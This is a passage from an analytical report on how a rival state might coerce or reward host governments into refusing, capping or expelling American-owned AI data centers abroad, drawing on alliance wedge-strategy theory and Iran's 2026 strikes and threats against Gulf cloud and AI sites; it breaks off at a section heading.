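# Wedge strategies that coerce hosts into refusing or expelling American AI compute

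## American AI data centers abroad and the choices open to a host

An AI data center is one or more neighboring buildings full of chips for training and running artificial intelligence models. American companies own most of the world's AI chips and are putting some of them in the Persian Gulf, Europe and Asia. Each of these foreign sites depends on the host government for land, electricity and permission to operate. A state that wants to reduce American computing capacity can therefore put pressure on the host government instead of attacking the site or bargaining with Washington.

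The host is the government of a country where American AI data centers are located. The patron is the United States, which protects many hosts militarily and controls the supply of the most advanced chips. The rival is a state that tries to separate the host from the patron, as Iran does in the Gulf. American AI compute here means data center capacity abroad that American companies own, operate or rent, or that runs on chips whose supply Washington can cut.

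A rival can use threats to deter a host or to compel it. The rival deters a host by keeping it from doing something new, such as approving a data center. It compels a host by making it act or stop something already under way, such as running an existing site. A host that is deterred only has to do nothing and can blame the market or the power grid, while a host that is compelled usually has to act against its patron in public.

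### Chips, megawatts and money

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, share a hardware owner or operator, and run specialized AI chips. Compute is the capacity of those chips to do calculations. The industry measures a site's size in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions) because the power a site can draw limits how many chips it can run. Chip counts are often secret, and they are a poor measure of compute because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one.

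A data center's capacity in megawatts can refer to IT power, which is what the servers and networks draw, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other overheads and is typically 20 to 50 percent higher. A site of just under 50 megawatts draws about as much as a small city like Albany, New York, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear power plant.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of IT power at $38 billion, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites Bank of America research that puts the hardware share higher, at about 80 percent. Operators typically install the chips at the end of construction and replace them every three to six years, so most of the money goes into equipment that is installed last and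 becomes outdated before the rest of the data center.

### The UAE-US AI Campus

Several parties have a stake in the largest foreign project, a planned 5 gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles of Abu Dhabi. The presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled the plan in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, builds the campus and American companies help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserve the compute for American hyperscalers (companies that run the largest cloud networks, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and approved cloud providers.

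The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It will cost $30 billion according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report from September 2026, and $37.9 billion according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. The figures may differ because the two sources measure the gigawatt differently, since Epoch AI's general cost model gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

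The buildings are Emirati, and the chips probably are too. Epoch AI thinks that G42 owns the chips and OpenAI, the American customer, uses them. The project also depends on American permission, because Nvidia can ship its best chips to the Gulf only under an export license, a government permit to send controlled technology to a foreign buyer. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes both the UAE and Saudi Arabia as dependent on such approvals. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. If the Emirati government expelled OpenAI, it would be emptying a building owned by a company that one of its own senior officials controls.

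Public evidence suggests that no part of the Abu Dhabi campus has opened yet. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In May, the Emirati ambassador to Washington announced that a first batch of chips had arrived (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August, an executive of Khazna, the Emirati company putting up the buildings, said that workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and that customers would get their capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Late in October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) still called the progress of the first phase unclear and noted that everything beyond it was only planned. On November 23, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction with 0 megawatts running and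 projected a December opening. Its latest satellite image is a year old, however, so some capacity could already be running without having been announced.

Ownership varies from site to site. Amazon runs its own data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. At Oxagon, on the Saudi coast, the infrastructure firm DataVolt will own and operate a site it is developing with the state-owned AI company Humain, and the cloud provider Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to rent up to 50 megawatts there, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). A demand that a host remove "American" data centers would therefore affect an American owner in some places, an American tenant in others, and elsewhere a local company whose only American tie is its chips.

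### Where the capacity stands

About 75 percent of high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025, and less than 5 percent was in the European Union, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. American data centers abroad are a small part of the total, and much of what companies and governments have announced is not yet built.

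The gap between planned and running capacity is widest in the Gulf. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) counted 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned capacity across the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Humain has since raised its targets to 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, 3 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, but its expanded Nvidia order covers up to 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an unnamed American client. Khazna has about 300 megawatts running in the UAE for all its customers, not only American ones. The Middle East has 3 percent of the world's commercial data centers, according to a CNN analysis reported in Romanian by Știrile ProTV in *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.

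Europe has more ordinary cloud capacity than AI capacity. Dublin is its only market among the world's twenty largest for hyperscale data centers, according to TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest*. Many of the new AI sites belong to intermediaries that rent to American companies. One is the British firm Nscale, whose main customers include Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic. It had five sites running in the autumn of 2026, with a combined 55 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода*. In Narvik, in northern Norway, it is constructing three buildings with 100 megawatts, due in 2027. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, names OpenAI as the customer.

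The largest known site in Asia is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, which has 473 megawatts and ranks fifth in the world on Epoch AI's list. DayOne is not American, so the site counts as American compute only to the extent that American firms rent it or it runs on chips whose supply Washington controls. The same condition applies to Project Southgate in Australia, which has 43 of a planned 1,600 megawatts running. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, so these figures are incomplete.

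### The levers a host holds

A government can stop a data center before it is built by withholding land or a building permit, and it need not give the real reason. Its strongest lever is probably the grid connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American site worth about $10 billion over its lifetime and found that each year of delay in starting up would cost roughly $550 million, more than if electricity prices doubled. Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK* reports that Microsoft has left its agreement for an Nscale site at Loughton, England, where grid officials reportedly did not expect to supply power until the 2030s. Microsoft's reasons are not public, and nothing suggests that anyone had a political motive. But a government that wanted an American tenant to leave could cause the same delay on purpose.

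How freely it could do so depends on who runs the utilities. Emirati officials can direct state-owned power companies to give AI projects priority, and presumably could also direct them to serve those projects last. In most other countries, utilities follow regulated procedures, which makes political interference slower and easier to spot. The Emirati state could also stop building power plants. At full load, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centers use today. The full campus would use the equivalent of a quarter of current national consumption, according to The National.

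Gulf hosts have financial leverage that few other hosts have. Soliman notes that under many of the agreements the Gulf states supply the project capital, which lowers the risk for the American companies. Their funds also invest directly in those companies. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds are discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A host under pressure could withhold such money without interfering with the data centers themselves.

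A host has legal powers over data centers that are already running. It can require that certain data stay in the country, make foreign cloud providers take local partners, and tax or inspect them. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that some governments can also compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. A host can go further through ownership law, by limiting foreign shareholdings or seizing a site outright. The gains from seizure would be limited, because the models need frequent updates from their makers and Washington could refuse export licenses for replacement chips.

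### What a rival could ask a host to do

The mildest demand is that the host refuse a new project. The host loses the investment and tax revenue, but no customer loses service. The company loses time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large site takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, not counting any delay from the war with Iran. A company refused early can start again elsewhere with few chips at stake, and the effect on American capacity appears only around the date the site would have opened. The host can change its mind at any time, but by then the company may have signed a contract for power in another country.

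A cap lets existing sites stay but stops further growth. If the UAE stopped after Stargate's first phase, every installed chip would keep running, but 4 of the 5 planned gigawatts would not be built. The loss would build up over the years in which the later phases were due to open, and the UAE would bear some of it, since its state companies are already financing a gas plant specifically for data centers. A host can lift a cap simply by deciding to, but that would not recover the years of lost growth.

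The effect of a cap depends on what it limits. Epoch AI projects that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will provide as much compute as 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the full gigawatt as much as about 2 million. That is eight times the compute on five times the power, because later chips do more per watt. A cap in megawatts would therefore let compute grow each time an operator replaced its hardware. A ban on bringing in new chips would gradually become an expulsion, because hardware is due for replacement every three to six years.

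The host could also restrict what a running site does, such as by barring military or intelligence work. The patron's armed forces would lose a service and the operator would lose some contracts, but the host would keep the investment. Such a rule could take effect within days if the operator has room for the work elsewhere, and the host could repeal it just as fast. Compliance is hard to check, however. An inspector can count servers, but the host would need the operator's records to learn what they are computing and for whom. A rival would have even less information. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards attacked Amazon's site in Bahrain over its support for American military and intelligence operations, and it is not obvious what evidence would have convinced Tehran that such work had stopped.

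Expulsion does the most damage, and does it fastest. A government can cut the power in hours, though removing the equipment would probably take months. The operator would immediately lose its income from the site, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate at nearly $200 million a month for a fully working 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Local customers would lose their service, and the host would be left with empty buildings and a damaged reputation among investors. The host would need new export licenses from the US government, which it had just offended, and companies willing to come back if it wanted to undo the decision. It would also lose influence, because it could no longer threaten to take the compute offline. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that even a single-digit share of world supply gives a host real power if that threat is credible.

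Nothing is confirmed to be running on the Emirati campus, so expulsion and refusal would for now have almost the same effect there. Across the Gulf, a rival would block far more American compute by obtaining a cap than by obtaining the removal of everything already installed.

### Dispersal and relocation

Spreading data centers over many sites or putting them underground, as the UAE has considered since Iran's attacks, is not a step on this scale, because the compute stays in the country, in the same hands and under the same licenses. A rival that wanted the compute gone has only made it more expensive for the host. Each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, and spreading the chips out can slow the training of large models, which works best when the chips are close together.

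Expulsion removes the compute from the host, but Americans can still use it elsewhere. By Epoch AI's cost proportions, about $5 billion of the $7.6 billion for Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would go to servers and networks, and much of that equipment can run in another building. Brookings, writing about theft, notes that standalone chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while some other designs are much harder to carry off. Workloads are easier to move than hardware, and Amazon shifted some to other regions after the strikes of March 2026. A strike that destroys chips, unlike expulsion, reduces the world's supply until replacements are made.

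Relocating the chips would also be difficult. If G42 owns them, OpenAI cannot simply ship them home, and Washington would have to approve any new destination abroad. A year in a warehouse could use up between a sixth and a third of their working life. The biggest obstacle is the shortage of buildings with enough power and cooling. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has named power as the company's biggest constraint. Chips that leave the Gulf might take up space that new chips would otherwise have filled. In that case, the United States would still lose some capacity until more space was built and connected.

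## What a wedge strategy is, and whether threats or rewards work better

A wedge strategy is a state's attempt to prevent, break up or weaken an alliance that threatens or obstructs it. The definition comes from the political scientist Timothy Crawford, and most later work builds on his article *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011). The state using the strategy, the divider, tries to weaken its main adversary by influencing the adversary's partner, the target. For AI data centers abroad, the divider is the rival, the adversary is the United States and the target is the host.

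*Soft wedging* (Wang and Li, 2025) sets out four goals that Crawford distinguishes. In realignment the target changes sides, and in dealignment it becomes neutral. In disalignment the target keeps its ally but cooperates less, and in prealignment the divider stops an alliance before it forms. A host that expelled American operators and filled the buildings with a rival's chips would come close to realignment. Capping American capacity would be disalignment, and turning away a first American project would be prealignment. A wedge can therefore succeed while the alliance survives, as *Wedge strategies in Russia-Japan relations* also notes.

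In reward wedging, the divider offers the target concessions and other inducements to draw it away from other states. Crawford calls this selective accommodation and distinguishes three types by what the divider gives up. In appeasement it gives up a primary interest, in compensation a secondary one, and in endorsement, where it takes the target's side in a dispute, a minor one. In 1939 Hitler granted Stalin territory in Eastern Europe, which kept the Soviet Union from joining Britain and France. Coercive wedging uses threats or punishment, in the hope that the allies will see under strain how far their interests differ.

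*Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg 2022), a study for the American research organization CNA, adds a third form, subversive wedging, which works inside the target's domestic politics. In the study's account, a trade deal or a sanction changes the conditions a government faces from outside, while subversion, such as a campaign to weaken its leader, changes who makes the decision. Although a bribe rewards the person who takes it, the CNA analysts group subversion with coercion because subversion harms the country.

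Dividers seldom use only threats or only rewards. In *China's Wedge Strategies*, Yin (2023) places wedge strategies on a scale from pure coercion to pure accommodation. Yin classifies a strategy as mainly coercive if the divider threatens the target's core interests and puts more of its resources into threats than into rewards, mainly accommodative if it does neither, and evenly mixed if it does only one. Even a mostly coercive strategy includes a promise, because the target has to believe that the pressure will stop once it complies.

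### Strategies that resemble wedging

A wedge works only if the host government decides to refuse or expel the compute, while a strike on a data center removes capacity whatever the host decides. One missile can serve both purposes, by destroying chips in one building and frightening the government out of approving the next. The demand that comes with the attack is the best evidence of which purpose the attacker intended.

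A rival can also try to deter the patron. In July 1954 Mao Zedong told the Chinese leadership to find ways of preventing a defense treaty between the United States and Taiwan, and in September Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island that Taiwan held. The shelling was meant to warn Washington that defending Taiwan could mean another war in Asia. The Eisenhower administration feared such a war, but it feared more for its reputation as a protector, and it signed the treaty that Taiwan had long wanted. Wallsh and colleagues count the episode as coercive wedging, although the decision that mattered was the patron's. This matters for data centers because a small host that turns one away doesn't have to worry, as a patron does, about what allies all over the world will conclude if it backs down.

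Binding is a patron's effort to keep an ally from leaving. In *動態的同盟理論* (2022), an article on the dynamics of alliances, the political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa treats every alliance as a balance between wedging from outside and binding from within. An alliance may therefore be quiet because the two forces cancel out.

Patrons can bind allies with rewards or threats, and scholars disagree about when they choose threats. Yin's earlier dissertation, *Accommodation or Coercion* (2022), argues that a patron threatens an ally that depends on it heavily, because the ally can hardly leave and the patron gives up nothing if the threat works. Izumikawa thinks that threats anger an ally and that patrons resort to them when they have too little to offer. Egypt in the 1970s fits Izumikawa's view better. The Soviet Union and Syria tried to hold Egypt with threats and punishments, which reinforced Cairo's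 belief that it belonged elsewhere. Washington can bind an AI host either way, since it can grant or refuse export licenses.

Pressure on a data center host most closely resembles what the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili call triadic coercion, in which a state threatens or punishes a government to make it act against a non-state group on its soil. They study Israel, which has repeatedly pressed its neighbors to stop armed groups from attacking across the border. An AI host is in a similar position, because the rival objects to someone else's activity on the host's territory. But a government usually has more leverage over a data center company than over an armed group, because it can revoke the company's license, raise its taxes or cut off its power. Pearlman and Atzili argue that triadic coercion tends to fail against weak regimes, which cannot control the group even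 if they want to. Gulf governments control land and electricity, so they could easily close a data center. It is less clear whether they would want to, because the company brings investment and has the backing of the United States.

### Crawford's case for rewards

Crawford argues that states form alliances mostly because they fear another state. If the divider threatens the target, the target has more to fear, so it values its ally's protection more and moves closer to that ally, an effect called blowback. If the divider instead makes a concession, such as territory, money or the settlement of a dispute, the target has less reason to fear the divider and less need of its ally.

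Crawford also expects rewards to work best when the divider asks for something modest and when it asks the target to keep doing what it already does. Neutrality is a smaller concession than deserting an ally, and a state that is already neutral doesn't have to change its policy. In 1940, Britain and the United States offered economic aid to Spain, which was short of money, in return for staying out of the war. Wallsh and colleagues think this probably kept German forces from taking Gibraltar.

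Success then depends on reward power, the ability to credibly give a target what it most wants. At a 2022 panel that Lee (2022) summarized for CNA, Crawford said a divider should ask whether it can offer more than its adversary on the issues that matter most to the target, and whether it can deliver the reward alone and soon enough. It should also ask how much harder its main adversary would be to influence if the target moved closer to that adversary. Crawford calls this the target's strategic weight, and it determines how much the divider should be willing to offer.

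His account of threats is less complete. A threat makes the ally's protection more valuable, but it also makes keeping the ally more dangerous. Blowback follows only if the first effect is larger, which depends on whether the target believes its ally can and will protect it. A target that doubts this may give in even though it fears the divider more than before.

Crawford's historical evidence cannot settle how the two effects compare. His book *The Power to Divide* (2022) examines eight episodes of diplomacy around the two world wars and concentrates on states that tried accommodation. These cases can show why some rewards succeed and others fail, but they provide little evidence of how threats would have worked in the same circumstances.

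### The First Moroccan Crisis

The standard example of blowback began in April 1904, when Britain and France signed the Entente Cordiale. France recognized British interests in Egypt, and Britain recognized French interests in Morocco. Kaiser Wilhelm II saw the agreement as a way to contain Germany. He decided to challenge France in Morocco to show the French that Britain would not come to their aid.

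In March 1905 the Kaiser appeared unexpectedly at the Moroccan port of Tangier. He said he respected Moroccan independence and expected Germany to have the same commercial rights as other powers. German diplomats added that France was violating an 1881 international agreement. At first the pressure worked. Britain was reluctant to risk war over Morocco, and the French prime minister, Maurice Rouvier, dismissed his foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé. Rouvier assured Berlin that nothing would change in Morocco and offered to settle the dispute in direct talks.

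Germany refused the offer and insisted on an international conference. This alarmed the British, as did Germany's simultaneous attempts to improve ties with Russia. France used the time to win support through side payments to Britain, Russia, Italy and Spain. The conference, which opened at Algeciras in January 1906, ended in France's favor, and the entente came out of the crisis stronger.

Wallsh and colleagues code the crisis as a failure with blowback, but they also write that German coercion might have counted as a win if the crisis had ended with Rouvier's concessions. Under threat, the French government had removed a minister and offered terms while its partner held back. Germany then turned down a limited gain in the hope of a larger one, which gave Britain a reason to step in. The crisis is better evidence for Crawford's advice to keep demands modest than for the view that threats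 cannot change a target's behavior.

### Izumikawa's reply

In *To Coerce or Reward?* (2013), Izumikawa agrees that dividers usually prefer rewards. He argues that they turn to coercion when the target's close tie to the main enemy poses a grave threat and they lack the reward power to loosen it. He considers coercion as viable as reward. His evidence is American policy toward the Sino-Soviet alliance.

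In the late 1940s the United States tried to win China over, but it turned to pressure after China allied with the Soviet Union in 1950. The National Security Council's 1953 policy statement, *U.S. Policy Towards Communist China*, explains why. It ruled out concessions large enough to satisfy China, which wanted Taiwan, the removal of Western forces from neighboring areas and the replacement of Western influence elsewhere in the Far East. It also found no evidence that smaller economic concessions would bring a settlement. In Izumikawa's terms, the United States had too little reward power, because it could not give China what China most wanted without giving up too much itself.

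The drafters also suggested that economic pressure might work by slowing China's industrialization and obliging the Soviet Union, the stronger partner, to keep bearing the burden of helping it. According to Izumikawa, this is roughly what happened. The American embargo led Beijing to ask Moscow for support when the Soviet government was struggling to meet demand at home, and the resulting friction contributed to the later split.

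It is uncertain how much the embargo contributed to the break. American officials judged in the same policy statement that the dangers to the alliance would come primarily from relations between the partners, and only secondarily from outside pressure or inducements. The statement proves that they wanted to damage the alliance and foresaw the burden on Moscow, but not that this burden caused a break that came years later. American policy also changed along the way. Andrew Taffer, one of the CNA analysts, told the 2022 panel that the United States divided the two powers by using coercion first and accommodation afterward.

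An AI host under threat could put a similar burden on Washington by asking for more air defenses, compensation for damage or guarantees to investors. The United States might tire of paying for data centers it could have built at home. The threat would then cause Crawford's blowback first, by drawing host and patron together, and Izumikawa's strain later, once the United States had to pay.

Yin objects that Izumikawa gives no way to measure reward power in advance, so an analyst is tempted to infer it from the result. Yin also objects that Izumikawa defines a state's reward power relative to its adversary's, which implies that the side with less to offer should always choose coercion. China often had less to offer than the superpower it was competing with, yet its choices varied from case to case.

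Yin proposes measuring leverage instead. A divider has more leverage when the target would find it harder to replace what the divider supplies, and when the divider can affect more vital interests. In his dissertation, a divider with strong leverage relies mainly on accommodation, while one with weak leverage uses coercion if the target cooperates closely with the adversary on security, and otherwise waits.

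### Nine cases compared

The most systematic comparison is the CNA study, in which Wallsh and colleagues examined six recent attempts by China and Russia to weaken American alliances and three older cases. The researchers could seldom prove the motive behind a particular policy, so they assumed that China and Russia generally want to divide these alliances. They judged each recent case at the end of a set period, by the divider's explicit aim if it had one and otherwise by how the target's relationship with the United States had changed. They counted blowback only if the target drew closer to its ally, not if it was merely angry at the divider.

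| Case | Divider's approach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and the British-French entente, 1904–1906 | Coercion | Failure with blowback |
| China and the US-Taiwan treaty, 1954–1955 | Coercion | Failure with blowback |
| United States and Egypt, 1970s | Coercion, then reward | Success |
| Russia and Germany, 2014–2018 | Reward, then subversion | Failure |
| Russia and Turkey, 2016–2019 | Reward | Success |
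| Russia and Greece, 2018–2019 | Subversion | Failure |
| China and South Korea, 2013–2017 | Reward, then coercion | Mixed |
| China and Australia, 2016–2021 | Subversion, then coercion | Failure with blowback |
| China and the Philippines, 2016–2021 | Coercion and reward together | Mixed |

The divider clearly succeeded in only two cases, and in both it ended up offering rewards. All three cases of blowback involved coercion. Of the five recent cases where China or Russia used coercion or subversion, three failed and two had mixed results.

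Coercion did produce limited gains. South Korea promised to restrict certain kinds of future security cooperation with the United States, though it kept the American missile defense system China objected to. Chinese shelling in the 1950s helped make Eisenhower unwilling to defend some of Taiwan's smaller islands. A result like South Korea's could be useful to a rival that wants a host to cap American data centers.

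Wallsh and colleagues explain how well rewards worked by how much reward power the state offering them had. The United States had a lot in Egypt because its influence over Israel let it arrange an Israeli withdrawal in the Sinai Peninsula, which the Soviet Union could not do. Russia could sell Turkey an air defense system that Ankara had long wanted. In Germany, Russia's early willingness to negotiate over Ukraine helped keep Chancellor Angela Merkel from taking a hard line in 2014, until she concluded that Vladimir Putin was not serious about diplomacy. Wallsh and colleagues rate Russia's reward power in Germany as low because Putin proved unwilling to deliver, but they learned this from the outcome of the case, which is the measurement problem Yin raised.

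Nine cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and some could have been coded differently. The CNA analysts list South Korea as a Chinese failure in their introduction and as a mixed result in their table. Egypt counts as a success for rewards, but Washington became generous only after turning down Egypt's requests for help and backing Israel in the 1973 war. Without Egypt, the only clear success for rewards is in a country that already had many grievances against its allies.

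The choice of cases also matters. Wallsh and colleagues chose the older cases for their parallels with the present, and in explaining the choice they note that the Moroccan and Taiwanese crises show how coercion can backfire. Two of the three cases of blowback therefore come from episodes that were already known for it. All six recent targets are American treaty allies, which probably have more confidence in American protection than other states do. Researchers may also miss threats that work at once, because a government that quietly drops a plan for fear of a neighbor's reaction may leave no public dispute to find.

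### What later studies add

Yang's *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024), a draft paper, addresses the problem of selection by studying statistically when a major power offers economic aid to a rival's ally. It uses data on pairs of countries for each year from 1960 to 2010. The main measure is the distance between the foreign policy positions of the ally and its patron. When that distance grows, the ally tends to receive more aid from the patron's rival. Yang argues that aid to a loyal ally could strengthen the opposing alliance, so the divider waits until the partners have quarreled.

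Yang does not test whether the aid succeeded, and assumes that any aid to a rival's ally is at least partly an attempt at wedging, though donors may have other motives. But if the pattern is right, dividers offer rewards where an alliance is already weakening. If Izumikawa is also right, they use coercion where the alliance is strong and they have little to offer. Rewards would then have the better record even if both methods worked equally well on the same target. CNA's comparison therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of rewards, though nobody has measured by how much.

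Yang also explains that a small ally whose own forces may add little can still be valuable to a major power as a site for bases. One of Yang's examples is Subic Bay, the American naval base that the Philippines told the United States to vacate after the Philippine Senate rejected an extension of the basing treaty. The two countries' defense treaty stayed in force, so the case shows that a host can remove an important American facility and remain an American ally. It is not evidence that outside pressure works, because the decision came from Philippine politics and not from a rival's wedge strategy.

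Wang and Li describe a milder method, which they call soft wedging. The divider uses official statements, speeches and diplomatic remarks to keep an existing disagreement alive, without offering or threatening anything. Their case is China's response to closer cooperation between Japan and South Korea since the 2010s. They conclude from official materials and expert interviews that China repeatedly reminded South Koreans of their historical grievances against Japan but avoided intervening openly. They distinguish soft wedging from inaction, because the divider speaks deliberately, and from the "hard" methods of reward and coercion, which require more of the divider and invite retaliation.

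Wang and Li call soft wedging effective, but their evidence supports their explanation of why China chose it more than their claim that it worked. The United States, Japan and South Korea broadened their cooperation in 2022 and agreed at Camp David in 2023 to hold regular summits and exercises. They might have cooperated more without the Chinese remarks, but we can't tell from this case. A rival could apply the method to data centers by reminding a host's public that American law reaches data held by American companies. This would require almost no resources and would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary debate.

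### How well the theory fits data centers

Crawford and Izumikawa wrote about military alliances, but a data center is a commercial asset, and many hosts have no defense treaty with the United States. The missing treaty is the smaller obstacle to applying their work, because Yin writes of alignments, meaning states' expectations about who will support them, so that the theory also covers security cooperation without a treaty. A Gulf state that relies on American weapons and chips is aligned with Washington in this sense. But its expectation of support may be weaker than a treaty ally's, and a target that doubts its patron is more likely to give in to a threat.

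Crawford's point about modest demands should apply to AI compute with little change. Whether it uses threats or rewards, a rival should have more success getting a host to refuse or cap new sites than to remove running ones, because a refusal leaves things as they are, while an expulsion is an open break with the patron.

Reward power should matter at least as much here as it does in alliances. By Yin's test, American leverage over a host with AI ambitions is strong as long as the host has no good substitute for the chips Washington controls. A rival without comparable chips would have to offer something else the host wants as much, and if it cannot, Izumikawa's theory suggests that it will turn to threats. A hostile neighbor can also make a valuable offer, to leave the host alone, but the host may not believe it.

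The prediction of blowback is less certain to hold for data centers. When a divider threatens a state to make it leave an alliance, the state clings to the alliance because it provides protection. A data center doesn't protect its host from attack. A frightened host could reasonably try to reduce its danger both by buying more American air defenses and by canceling an American data center. Under the CNA study's rules, the purchase would look like blowback and the cancellation like a success for the rival.

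The decisions could become linked again in two ways. Washington could protect the host only as long as it accepts American compute, so that canceling a site would put the defenses at risk. Or the host might believe that the United States will fight harder for a country where American companies have expensive equipment. In either case, a threat could lead the host to ask for more data centers, as Crawford's argument would suggest.

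Crawford's triangle also leaves out companies, since its only decision-makers are three governments. A data center has owners, tenants, lenders and insurers, and any of them can withdraw even if the host and the patron both want the project to continue. A threat that fails to move the host government may still persuade a company to build elsewhere. The rival would then get part of what it wanted without dividing the host from its patron, and an observer who saw only the cancellation could mistake a business decision for a successful wedge.

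A state that leaves an alliance gives up a promise of help, but a host that expels American compute may also give up its own companies' investment, as the UAE would in Abu Dhabi. This should make expulsion harder to obtain than a comparable military concession, though the investment matters much less when a project is only planned.

Crawford's definition of wedging requires an acceptable cost to the divider. In his account, how much cost is acceptable depends on the target's strategic weight, or how much it adds to the adversary's strength. Most AI compute is in the United States and operators can move some of the rest, so a rival that cares only about total American capacity would gain little from one host's refusal. That refusal would matter more to a rival with a local aim, such as keeping American military computing out of its neighborhood or showing other governments that ties to Washington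 bring danger.

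## Iran's missile threats to Gulf hosts in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched a surprise offensive against Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, and by restricting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Over the following months it damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain and threatened many other American companies. In October a senior Iranian politician told governments in the region to stop supplying certain AI companies. That demand fits the definition of coercive wedging, but the earlier strikes and threats mostly don't, because they came with no request that a host government could have granted.

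### The strikes of March and April

The first damage came on March 1. Amazon reported that "objects" had struck one of its data centers in the UAE and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power, according to 404 Media. Trouble began in Bahrain early the next day, and Amazon first called it a localized power issue that it expected to take at least a day to repair. About 18 hours later, it confirmed that drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had struck close to one in Bahrain, according to the notices logged in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The facilities had structural damage and had lost power, and water from the firefighting had ruined some equipment. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

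Amazon divides its cloud into regions and each region into availability zones, each a cluster of one or more data centers. A region should keep working if one zone fails. The March drone strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *Trump helped build the Middle East's AI ambitions* (Liu and Eadicicco, 2026) mentions a new disruption in Bahrain in late March, and Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* describes another strike around the start of April. Amazon says the loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline.

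On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region, or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Work on the other two UAE zones continued. Most customers had already moved to other regions, many on Amazon's advice after the first strikes. Amazon expects to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so that region will probably be out of service for at least nine months.

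It is hard to tell how much AI compute the strikes removed. Amazon listed only ordinary cloud products, such as storage, databases and rented servers, as disrupted, and it has not disclosed how many machines it lost or whether they included AI chips. But Iran showed that a few cheap drones could close an American data center in the Gulf for months.

### Threats to companies and to Stargate UAE

In March Iran also began naming companies, threatening technological infrastructure linked to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia and Palantir. On March 31 the Revolutionary Guards, who run Iran's missile program, extended the threat to 18 American firms with facilities in the region. *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the Guards accused the firms of taking an active part in terrorist plots. The list included the carmaker Tesla and the aircraft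 maker Boeing, so it was not specifically about AI. A company could respond by moving its staff or equipment out of the Gulf, but Iran gave the host governments no instructions.

A few days later the Iranian military released a video about Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. The video showed the campus and photographs of executives from its partner companies. A spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, promised "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, as Donald Trump had threatened to do.

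Iran was trying to deter the United States by threatening something valuable on a host's territory. The UAE could not meet Iran's condition itself, because it does not decide what American aircraft bomb. It could only ask Washington to hold back. Closing the campus would have removed one target, but Zolfaghari had also threatened power plants, which the UAE would still have needed.

A ceasefire took effect on April 8. Soliman wrote in late May that the exchange of attacks on power plants had still not happened, and Iran had not struck the campus. The threat may have helped restrain the United States. But the ceasefire came within a week of the threat, and the United States had other reasons to hesitate, such as the danger to world energy supplies.

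### The July missiles

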